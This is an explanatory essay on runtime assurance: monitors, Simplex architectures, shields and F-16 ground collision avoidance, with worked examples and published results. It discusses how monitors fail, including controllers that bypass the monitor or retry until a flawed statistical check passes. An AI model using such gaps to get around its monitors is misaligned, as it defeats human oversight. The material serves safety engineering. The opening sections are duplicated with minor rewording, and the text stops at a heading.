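# Shielding and runtime assurance: enforcing safety while leaving the optimizer unrestricted

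## What runtime assurance is and what it leaves free

Runtime assurance is a control engineering technique for running a machine safely under a controller that nobody has managed to verify. This primary controller may be a human pilot, a neural network or a language model. It proposes an action, and a much simpler component, the monitor, checks the action before it takes effect. An acceptable action goes through unchanged. If the action is unacceptable, the system instead carries out either a corrected version or the output of a backup controller, a simpler design that engineers have analysed and trust. Engineers have used runtime assurance in cars, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, and in the past decade researchers have also applied it to machine-learning systems.

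*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, treats the monitor and its substitutes as a single function. The function takes the system's current state and the primary controller's proposed input, and returns the input that the machine actually receives. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close to the proposed input as safety allows. The primary controller handles speed, fuel and mission success, and the monitor needs no information about them.

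### Specification and environment model

A monitor checks proposed actions against a specification that people must write in advance. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, or what may happen with at most a given probability. The monitor uses an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions, to predict the effects of a proposed action.

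Specifications in this field usually express safety properties, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains as statements that "something bad never happens". Its example is a delivery drone that must never collide with a moving or static obstacle. The paper also counts a deadline, such as reaching the target within 30 minutes, because a drone still in the air after 30 minutes has broken the rule at an identifiable moment. "The drone reaches its target eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight can break it, so a monitor would have no moment at which to step in.

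The exact form of a safety requirement matters, because a cap on expected damage permits a system that nearly always does no harm but very occasionally does a great deal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned environment models, distinguishes limits on averages like this one from limits on the probability of an event and from rules that every run must satisfy. It warns that proving a system meets one kind of requirement does not prove it meets another.

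A system can easily satisfy a specification of this kind by doing nothing. *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe control for robots by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), notes that a robot avoids catastrophic failure if it is never turned on. Könighofer and colleagues therefore ask that a monitor be permissive as well as safe, meaning that it blocks no action the specification allows. A primary controller that never proposes anything unsafe then behaves exactly as it would without the monitor.

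### Why being safe now is not enough

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall and the specification is that it must not hit it. A monitor that only checks whether the car has hit the wall would be useless, because the car has to start braking well before then. A car moving at speed v with maximum braking b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) before stopping. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. A car 10 metres from the wall at that speed has not yet violated the specification, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 15.5 m/s. To avoid the crash, it had to start braking at least 15 metres earlier.

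Control engineers distinguish these two conditions. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies the specification, which here means every state in which the car is short of the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which some available control can keep the specification satisfied from then on. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/2b. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a braking limit of one unit, and illustrate the difference between the sets with a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

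What makes the safe set useful is a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, stays inside for as long as that controller runs. Full braking does this for the car. Each metre that the braking car travels brings the wall one metre closer and also shortens the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the margin between the two never shrinks. A car that starts braking with a margin of zero stops at the wall and touches it at zero speed. (Real designs add a buffer.)

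The monitor can now accept or reject an action based on the state it leads to. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the car is 27.5 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. If the driver proposes to hold that speed, the car will be 25.5 metres away at the next check and will need 25 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the action. If the driver proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be about 25.5 metres away but will need nearly 25.8 to stop, so the monitor rejects it. If the driver holds 20 m/s until the next check, the monitor will then reject holding it any longer.

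A set is forward invariant only under a particular controller, so the size of the safe set a design can use depends on the controller. With a gentler backup that brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the monitor has to interfere much earlier. The largest safe set that any control could achieve is called the viability kernel, or maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues observe that finding some safe set is usually not hard, since the set of all states in which the robot is motionless often works, but that finding one large enough to be useful is difficult.

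The guarantee depends on the environment model. If the monitor in this example assumes braking of 8 m/s² but rain has cut it to 4 m/s², it will let the car come within 25 metres of the wall at full speed and then apply the brakes too late, and the car will hit the wall at about 14 m/s. The monitor's logic is still correct, but its assumption about braking is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model, and that a shield cannot prevent a danger the model leaves out.

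### The guarantee and its conditions

Hobbs and colleagues call a mechanism assured when its output is always verifiably safe, and they state that an assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". Within the model, this follows by induction. The system starts in the safe set, which is constructed so that the backup never takes the system out of it. At each step, the monitor admits the proposed action only if the next state is also in the safe set; otherwise the backup acts. The system therefore stays in the safe set at every step, however the primary controller chooses its proposals.

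*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, draft preprint) proves a version of this for systems with noise and imperfect sensors. The monitor publishes a set of approved actions at each step. The probability of any violation over a run is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the approved set contains a bad action, plus the residual risk in the design-time safety case, which covers the backup. The bound holds for every possible primary controller, including a hostile one that can see the true state of the world, and it still holds if one controller replaces another during a run. A poor controller reduces performance because the backup has to step in more often.

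The proof also depends on the primary controller having no other route to the machine, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. If the controller can write directly to the actuators even some of the time, the bound no longer holds.

The monitor must also remain reliable when the primary controller can retry after a rejection. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action statistically and wrongly passes a bad one 5% of the time. If the controller can keep submitting candidates until one passes, and the test errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad action passes is 40% with ten bad candidates and 92% with fifty. This can happen without a malicious controller; Wan and colleagues point out that some planners sample many options and retry after a rejection in normal operation. They propose bounding the chance that the approved set contains *any* bad action,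 which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate per candidate.

No monitor can distinguish between conditions that produce identical sensor readings. Suppose the car's sensors give the same readings on dry road and on ice, and 20 m/s is safe at this distance on dry road but fatal on ice. A monitor that permits that speed 90% of the time on dry road will also permit it 90% of the time on ice. The designer can either allow only speeds that are safe on both surfaces or establish beforehand that the car will never meet ice.

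The phrase "whatever the primary controller" is therefore best read as a statement about what the proof assumes. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence in safety, and that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller. That seems to me like sound engineering, though "some confidence" is hard to formalize in a theorem.

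## What runtime assurance is and what it leaves free

Runtime assurance is a control engineering technique for safely running a machine under a controller that nobody has verified. This primary controller may be a human pilot, a neural network or a language model. It proposes an action, and a much simpler component, the monitor, checks the proposal before it takes effect. If the action is acceptable, the system carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the system carries out either a corrected version or the output of a backup controller, a simpler design that engineers have analysed and trust. Engineers have used runtime assurance in cars, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, and in the past decade researchers have also applied it to machine-learning systems.

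*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, treats the monitor and its substitutes as a single function. The function takes the system's current state and the primary controller's proposed input, and returns the input the machine receives. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close to the proposed input as safety allows. The primary controller handles speed, fuel and mission success, and the monitor needs no information about them.

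### Specification and environment model

A monitor checks actions against a specification that people have to write in advance. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, or may happen with at most a given probability. The monitor predicts the results of a proposed action using an environment model, which is a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions.

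Specifications in this field usually express safety properties, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains as statements that "something bad never happens". The paper's example is a delivery drone that must never collide with a moving or static obstacle. It also counts deadlines, such as reaching the target within 30 minutes, because a drone still in the air after 30 minutes has broken the rule at an identifiable moment. "The drone reaches its target eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight can violate it, and so a monitor would never have a point at which to step in.

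The exact form of a safety guarantee determines what it rules out. A cap on expected damage, for instance, permits a system that is almost always harmless but very rarely causes great damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned environment models, distinguishes limits on averages from limits on the probability of an event and from rules that must hold in every run, and warns against treating a proof of one as a proof of another.

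A system can easily satisfy a specification of this kind by doing nothing. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe control for robots, that a robot that is never turned on avoids catastrophic failure. Könighofer and colleagues therefore ask that a monitor be permissive as well as safe, meaning that it blocks no action the specification allows. A primary controller that never proposes an unsafe action then behaves exactly as it would without a monitor.

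### Why being safe now is not enough

If the specification is that a car must not hit a wall, a monitor that only checks whether the car has crashed is useless, because it detects the violation too late to prevent it. A car moving at speed v with maximum braking b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², that distance is 25 metres. A car 10 metres from the wall at that speed has not yet violated the specification, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 15.5 m/s. It needed to start braking at least 15 metres earlier.

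Control engineers distinguish these two conditions. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies the specification, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which some available control can avoid every violation from then on. For the car, this means that the distance to the wall is at least v²/2b. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a braking limit of one unit, and illustrate the difference between the sets with a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

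What makes the safe set useful is a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, stays inside for as long as that controller runs. Full braking does this for the car. Each metre that the braking car travels brings the wall one metre closer and also shortens the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the margin between the two never shrinks. A car that starts braking with a margin of zero comes to rest just at the wall. (Real designs add a buffer.)

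The monitor can now evaluate actions by the state they lead to. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the car is 27.5 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. If the driver proposes to hold that speed, the car will be 25.5 metres away at the next check and will need 25 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the action. If the driver proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be about 25.5 metres away but will need nearly 25.8 to stop, so the monitor rejects it. If the car holds its speed, the monitor will reject holding it again at the next check.

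Forward invariance is defined relative to a controller, so the size of the usable safe set depends on the controller chosen. With a gentler backup that brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the monitor has to intervene much earlier. The largest safe set that any control could achieve is called the viability kernel, or maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues observe that the difficulty is finding a safe set large enough to be useful, since finding some safe set is usually easy (the states in which a robot stands still, clear of any obstacle, already form one).

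If the monitor assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² but rain has cut that to 4, it will let the car get within 25 metres of the wall at full speed before braking, and the car will hit the wall at about 14 m/s even though the monitor's logic worked as designed. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the environment model, and that no monitor can prevent a danger the model leaves out.

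### The guarantee and its conditions

Hobbs and colleagues call a mechanism assured when its output is always verifiably safe, and they state that an assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". This guarantee holds within the model. The system starts in the safe set, and at each step the monitor admits the proposed action only if the next state is also in that set. Otherwise the backup acts, which by construction always keeps the system in the safe set. The system therefore stays in the safe set at every step, however the primary controller chooses its proposals.

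*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft preprint, proves a version of this for systems with noise and imperfect sensors. The monitor computes a set of approved actions at each step. The probability of any violation during a run is at most the chance that the approved set contains a bad action, summed over all steps, plus the residual risk in the design-time safety case, which covers the backup. The bound holds for every possible primary controller, including a hostile one with access to the true state of the world, and it still holds if one controller replaces another mid-run. A poor controller reduces performance because the backup takes over more often.

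The proof also shows that the guarantee holds only if the primary controller has no other route to the machine, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. If the controller can write directly to the actuators even some of the time, the bound no longer holds.

Runtime assurance must also account for retries. Suppose a monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly passes a bad action 5% of the time. If the primary controller can keep submitting candidates until one passes, and the test errors are independent, then the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is 40% after ten bad candidates and 92% after fifty. The controller need not be malicious; Wan and colleagues point out that planners that sample many options and retry after a rejection do this in normal operation. They propose bounding the chance that the approved set contains *any* bad action, which is a stricter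 requirement than a low error rate per candidate.

They also prove that any monitor must permit an action equally often in situations its sensors can't distinguish. Suppose the car's sensors give identical readings on dry road and on ice, and 20 m/s is safe at this distance on dry road but fatal on ice. A monitor that permits this speed 90% of the time on dry road will also permit it 90% of the time on ice. The designer can either allow only speeds that are safe on both surfaces or establish beforehand that the car will never meet ice.

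So the phrase "regardless of the chosen primary controller" describes what the proof assumes, and is a poor reason to ignore what the primary controller is like. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to raise confidence in a system's safety, but they still want some confidence in the primary controller itself.

### What stays free

The guarantee does not depend on what the primary controller optimizes for, how it searches or how strongly it optimizes. If a cautious driver is replaced by one who wants to reach the wall as soon as possible, the new driver will hold full speed up to the edge of the safe set, the monitor will brake there, and the same safety argument will still apply.

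Hsu and colleagues state this as a proposition about finding the best-performing controller among those that never violate the specification. A perfect monitor overrides only the actions that would leave the maximal safe set. An optimizer acting through such a monitor cannot reach the failure states, so it can ignore safety altogether and still achieve the same best performance. The review notes that nobody can compute a perfect monitor for most robots of practical interest. Real monitors work with smaller safe sets and so also block some safe actions. The primary controller still optimizes freely, but over fewer actions.

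Mild optimization takes the opposite approach, limiting how hard a system optimizes without restricting which actions are available. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* gives the example of an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops, with no drive to perfect its score. A satisficer takes the first action that clears a threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of actions drawn from a distribution that people trust, which limits how much more likely any extreme action can become. The motive is that people may be unable to write down everything they care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer, describes a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A monitor would stop it only if the specification ruled out crashing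 the market and the model could predict crashes. A quantilizer doesn't need a list of such harms, and can be fairly safe even if some actions in its pool are terrible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is probably good. But a quantilizer gives up performance in every situation, including safe ones, whereas the monitored car loses none until it nears the wall. Because of this constant loss, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits of this sort to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

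### Names for the same idea

Engineers in different fields have reinvented runtime assurance many times, and the vocabulary shows it. Hobbs and colleagues list emergency braking, active safety, sandboxing and conflict resolution among its aliases. The primary controller also appears as the advanced, complex or nominal controller, and the backup as the recovery, safety or reversionary controller. (A recovery controller handles the emergency and hands control back; a reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the task.)

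The more common names refer to designs that respond differently to a rejected action. Suppose the car is now 25.5 metres from the wall and the driver wants to hold 20 m/s. In the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, control switches to the backup, which here brakes at the full 8 m/s². A safety filter, in the narrow sense, changes the driver's input as little as it can, here by braking at about 6 m/s², which is enough to keep the car in the safe set for the next tenth of a second. A shield is a monitor that software computes from the specification and the environment model, usually for a system that learns by trial and reward. It may replace a bad action or give the learner a list of safe ones to choose from.

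The terminology is not settled. Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" for the whole family, including switching designs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses "runtime assurance" as the general term and treats filters and Simplex as types of it, while *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its runtime layer on Simplex and puts shielding inside that. Hobbs and colleagues' definition of runtime assurance excludes reference governors, which alter the command going into the primary controller, because runtime assurance acts on the controller's output.

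Engineers who use runtime assurance need to know why to choose it over trying to verify the primary controller, train it to be careful or make it optimize less, and what it needs in order to work. The car had a one-line specification, a known braking limit and a backup that always helps, but few machines have all three.

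## The Simplex architecture: a simple verified controller behind a complex one

Computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software without stopping the machine. Sha made the general argument in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's slide presentation of the article, which has the same title, describes a laboratory where users submitted software over the web to balance a real inverted pendulum. They could plant bugs in their code, and the system would take back control before the pendulum fell.

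In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Correct order is critical, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a complex program that is much faster. They can still use the fast program if it handles the list through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or alter one. The component then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. Without the limit on alterations, the fast program could pass this check by returning 1, 2, 3 for every input. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct no matter what does the fast sorting, which Sha notes could even be a person.

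### Why the backup should be simple

Sha's case for a simple backup starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, extra development effort brings diminishing returns, and every budget is finite. As a model that satisfies them, he takes the probability that a program works correctly for a time t to be

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant.

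With kt = 1, C = 1 and E = 10, a single program that receives the whole budget works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If three teams share the budget and write independent versions, each version works 74% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 83% of the time. If half the budget instead goes to the complex program and half to a backup one tenth as complex, the complex program works 82% of the time and the backup 98%. If their failures are independent and a perfect test detects them, the pair fails 0.4% of the time.

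Much of that gain comes from the test, since three full-complexity versions with the same perfect test would fail only 1.7% of the time. Foo reports that Sha considered independent faults and perfect tests hard to achieve in practice. The formula is an assumption chosen to fit the postulates, so it illustrates the reasoning but can't predict the reliability of a real system.

### Checking the state instead of the command

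Engineers can check that a list is in order, but they often cannot tell whether a complex flight controller's command is correct. Sha's solution is to examine the state the command would produce. If a simpler controller could still recover the aircraft from that state, the system can safely execute the command, even if it is a poor choice.

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller is the primary one and may contain neural networks and run on ordinary commercial software. The high-assurance controller is the backup. It uses a well-understood control law, designed to be stable over as wide a range of states as possible, and runs on a minimal operating system and fault-tolerant hardware. The decision module is the monitor that switches between them.

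Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight-control programs. The normal one is new and sophisticated, and provides optimized control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal program should fly the aircraft only within the range of states that the secondary program can stabilize.

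The Simplex architecture works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup controller or the monitor, and both run on time. Sha and his collaborators proposed building the backup into a programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system could not affect it.

### Deriving the switching rule

Engineers first write the machine's limits, such as a maximum engine speed, as inequalities that define the constraint set. Simplex uses a safe set within the constraint set, called the recovery region. The backup can also bring the machine to its target from any state in that region.

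The 2001 article finds this region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases whenever the backup is in control, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. So if the quantity starts below a given level, it stays there. For a machine with linear dynamics, the states below that level form an ellipsoid, and standard optimization software can find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

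Suppose a cart on a rail must stay within one metre of the centre. Its position relative to the centre is x, its velocity is v, and the backup controller applies an acceleration of −x − v, which pulls the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. Under the backup, the function V = 1.5x² + xv + v² changes at the rate −x² − v², so it decreases until the cart rests at the centre. When the cart is one metre from the centre, V is at least 1.25 at any velocity. If the backup takes over while V is below 1.25, the cart therefore never reaches that distance, so the monitor must switch to the backup before V rises to 1.25.

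This rule is safe but conservative. At the centre of the rail it allows speeds up to about 1.12 m/s, although the backup could keep the cart on the rail even at 1.83 m/s. According to the 2001 article, this should matter little, because a complex controller is usually stable over a smaller range of states than the backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, treat the conservatism as a real drawback, especially on nonlinear machines.

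Reachability analysis can give a larger region. Software starts from a set of states, computes every state the machine could pass through under the backup, and checks that all of them are within the limits and lead to a region already proved stable. This takes a lot of computation, and approximation errors can build up over time. Both methods also need a good model of the machine. Where none exists, as in much of chemical processing, Foo notes that engineers may have to establish the recovery region by experiment.

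The switching rule must also allow for the time between checks. Suppose the monitor of the car heading for a wall checks every T = 0.1 seconds, sees only the car's position and speed, and knows that the driver can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s². With maximum braking b = 8 m/s², it must switch to the backup whenever the gap is smaller than

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, the car could travel 2.0 metres and speed up to 20.3 m/s before the next check, and it would then need another 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore switches when the gap falls below about 27.8 metres. The monitor in the earlier example could switch later because it also received the driver's command.

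### Black-Box Simplex

Engineers have no general method for building a provably safe backup controller for nonlinear machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for such a controller by checking individual recovery plans while the machine runs.

The system starts with a plan that is known to be safe forever, such as staying at rest. At each step, the primary controller proposes a command. The backup then constructs a plan that begins with this command and continues with a recovery, and the monitor predicts the states it would lead to. If every predicted state is within the limits, and repeating the last command forever is safe, the monitor replaces the stored plan with the new one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan. Either way, the machine executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes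 it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

For the car, a plan might be to follow the driver's command for a tenth of a second, brake fully and then remain stopped. At 27.5 metres and 20 m/s, the driver proposes to hold speed. The plan would stop the car half a metre from the wall, so the monitor accepts it. At the next check the gap is 25.5 metres, and another tenth of a second at the same speed would leave too little room to stop. The monitor rejects the new plan and continues the stored one, whose next command is to brake. If a software bug had made the backup propose accelerating instead of braking, the monitor would have rejected that plan too.

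The safety proof is a short induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and executing the first command of a safe plan leaves a safe remainder. The system is therefore safe even if the primary controller and the backup both produce nonsense. A second theorem shows that the primary controller always keeps control if each of its commands allows some recovery, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

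Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers used numerical optimization, which the researchers cut short so that it sometimes gave unsafe results. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

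In the second simulation, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers have mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. The Black-Box Simplex monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
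|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the neural networks alone forced much larger detours. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These results depend on an accurate model and enough computing time. The monitor checked the aircraft plans by simulating them, without a margin for wind or modelling error. For seven of the robots, the researchers also computed every state reachable under bounded sensor errors or disturbances, which took at most about 2 milliseconds. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so a single processor would need about 16 seconds to check one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. With one processor per aircraft,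 the check would take about 1.1 seconds. If a check runs out of time, the monitor aborts it and follows the stored plan, so slow computation reduces performance but does not by itself compromise safety.

### Returning control and retraining

A monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it returns control as soon as the machine is back inside the recovery region, a small disturbance can trigger another switch, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. To avoid this, monitors commonly wait until the machine is well inside the region. For the cart, the monitor could switch to the backup just before V reaches 1.25 and return control only once V has fallen to 1.0. Black-Box Simplex returns control whenever a new plan passes its check.

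An unchanged primary controller may repeat the mistake that led to the switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds a module that retrains a neural primary controller during operation. When the network proposes an action from which the backup could not recover, the module records the action with a penalty. The module can also collect the network's proposals, without executing them, while the backup is in control.

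*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) compares two ways of gathering training data during a recovery. The first records the backup's actions and their results. The second computes the action the network would have taken and simulates the result for one time step. The paper favors the first because it needs no simulation. Its retraining method also keeps the network's original training data and replaces it gradually, which makes learning more stable. The safety guarantee holds even if retraining fails, as long as the network cannot alter the monitor or the backup.

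### Switching later

Blending the two controllers is one way to reduce unnecessary switching. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats ordinary Simplex as a weighted sum in which one controller has weight 1 and the other 0, and lets the weights vary. This makes the handover smoother, but the blended command can be bad even when both original commands are good. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree. Jäger and colleagues therefore consider blended designs difficult to prove safe.

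Their own design keeps the hard switch and enlarges the recovery region in two ways. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of a planned path, and how well it can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Before deployment, software computes a separate region for each range of curvature. During operation, the monitor uses only the regions for the curvature ahead, instead of always assuming the worst bend. The robot also has two backup controllers, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that recovers sooner. The monitor allows an action if either backup could recover from the resulting state.

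The researchers tested this in 1,000 simulated runs, reversing the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each. With both backups available, the monitor switched when the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path, about three centimetres farther than the 0.406 metres with the slower backup alone. The robot never strayed more than a metre from the path.

The same rule failed on the physical robot, which ended up more than 11 metres off the path in one test. The monitor looked only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. That was enough in simulation, where the robot matched the model exactly, but the real robot has inertia and wheel slip that the model omits. In a more realistic simulator, looking ten steps ahead seemed to be enough, but on the real robot the pair of backups still broke the one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a 15-step lookahead kept every configuration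 safe, with a maximum deviation below 0.69 metres.

With a 12-step lookahead, the system then supervised a neural network trained on recordings of human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision. These results are encouraging, but the researchers set the lookahead by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover the real robot. The longer lookahead also makes the monitor switch earlier, which removes some of the freedom that the larger region was meant to provide.

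### When the machine itself changes

A model that was accurate at the factory can become wrong after the machine is damaged. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a cart whose damaged wheels increase its friction, so that the original recovery region no longer applies. *RSimplex* adds a component that estimates the discrepancy between the machine's motion and the model's prediction. The system switches to the backup when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold or when the machine is about to leave its recovery region. The estimate remains valid even if the primary controller is issuing bad commands. The backup is designed to tolerate discrepancies up to a known size.

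This handles only some physical failures. The proofs assume that engineers know bounds on the discrepancy, that failures do not follow one another too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators work. Rain that halves a car's braking power would fall outside the theory because it changes how the car responds to a command. The lost braking power would also be hard to detect in time, since a car cruising at constant speed moves the same way whether or not its brakes would work.

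### Faults in perception

A verified backup offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the primary controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that drawing two controllers separately in a diagram does not prove they are independent. A safety case must examine the sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and communication links they share.

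Researchers have applied Simplex to perception as well as control. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, used it in a laboratory where model cars kept colliding because the vision system misjudged their positions. The new vision system reported positions correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence in them, so that other software could stop any car whose position was uncertain.

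A more recent design, Perception Simplex, protects a self-driving car when its neural networks miss an obstacle. A separate, simpler program detects obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It provably detects any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

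*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets this safety program use the neural network's lane detection. The program still brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane. In simulation, the researchers made the neural network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed every time and both protected versions stopped. When it was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed 10% of its routes and the new design 70%, without collisions. In a separate simulator, the safety program reported the missed obstacle to the route planner and let it replan before taking over. With this change, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

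Using information from an unverified network could undermine the safety program. Bansal and colleagues therefore allow it for functions whose outputs neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it, but prohibit it for functions that feed into detection, such as shared preprocessing. A fault in one of those functions could otherwise disable both the network's detector and the safety program.

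The guarantee covers missed obstacles only when lane detection is correct. If lane detection also fails, the new design can be more dangerous than its predecessor, because it may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake for it. The researchers acknowledge this added risk but argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That argument is reasonable if the two failures rarely coincide, but lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so a single cause such as fog could affect both. The proofs also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the experiments took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

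## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 and runtime assurance in aviation

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. It predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, takes control at the last moment, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force began installing it in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

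In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded at about 11,000 feet and another at about 8,000, and the instructor shouted three times over the radio, but the student did not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the instructor at first could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft.

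### Predicting the recovery

The monitor repeatedly predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with the ground. It does not need to determine whether the pilot is conscious. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), a briefing by the project's NASA manager, describes the steps.

The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its existing sensors. It then searches a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile. This is conservative, because the software treats a hill slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

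Next, the software simulates a recovery in which the aircraft continues briefly on its present course, rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and climbs away. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's weight, the equipment it is carrying and its available thrust. If the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain profile, the autopilot flies the same manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

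This is a Simplex design in which the monitor simulates the backup in flight, without a precomputed recovery region. The backup is a single fixed manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognized it from their training. It suits fighters because they climb very well. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that slower aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so their systems choose among at least three manoeuvres: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

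### Why preventing collisions ranks last

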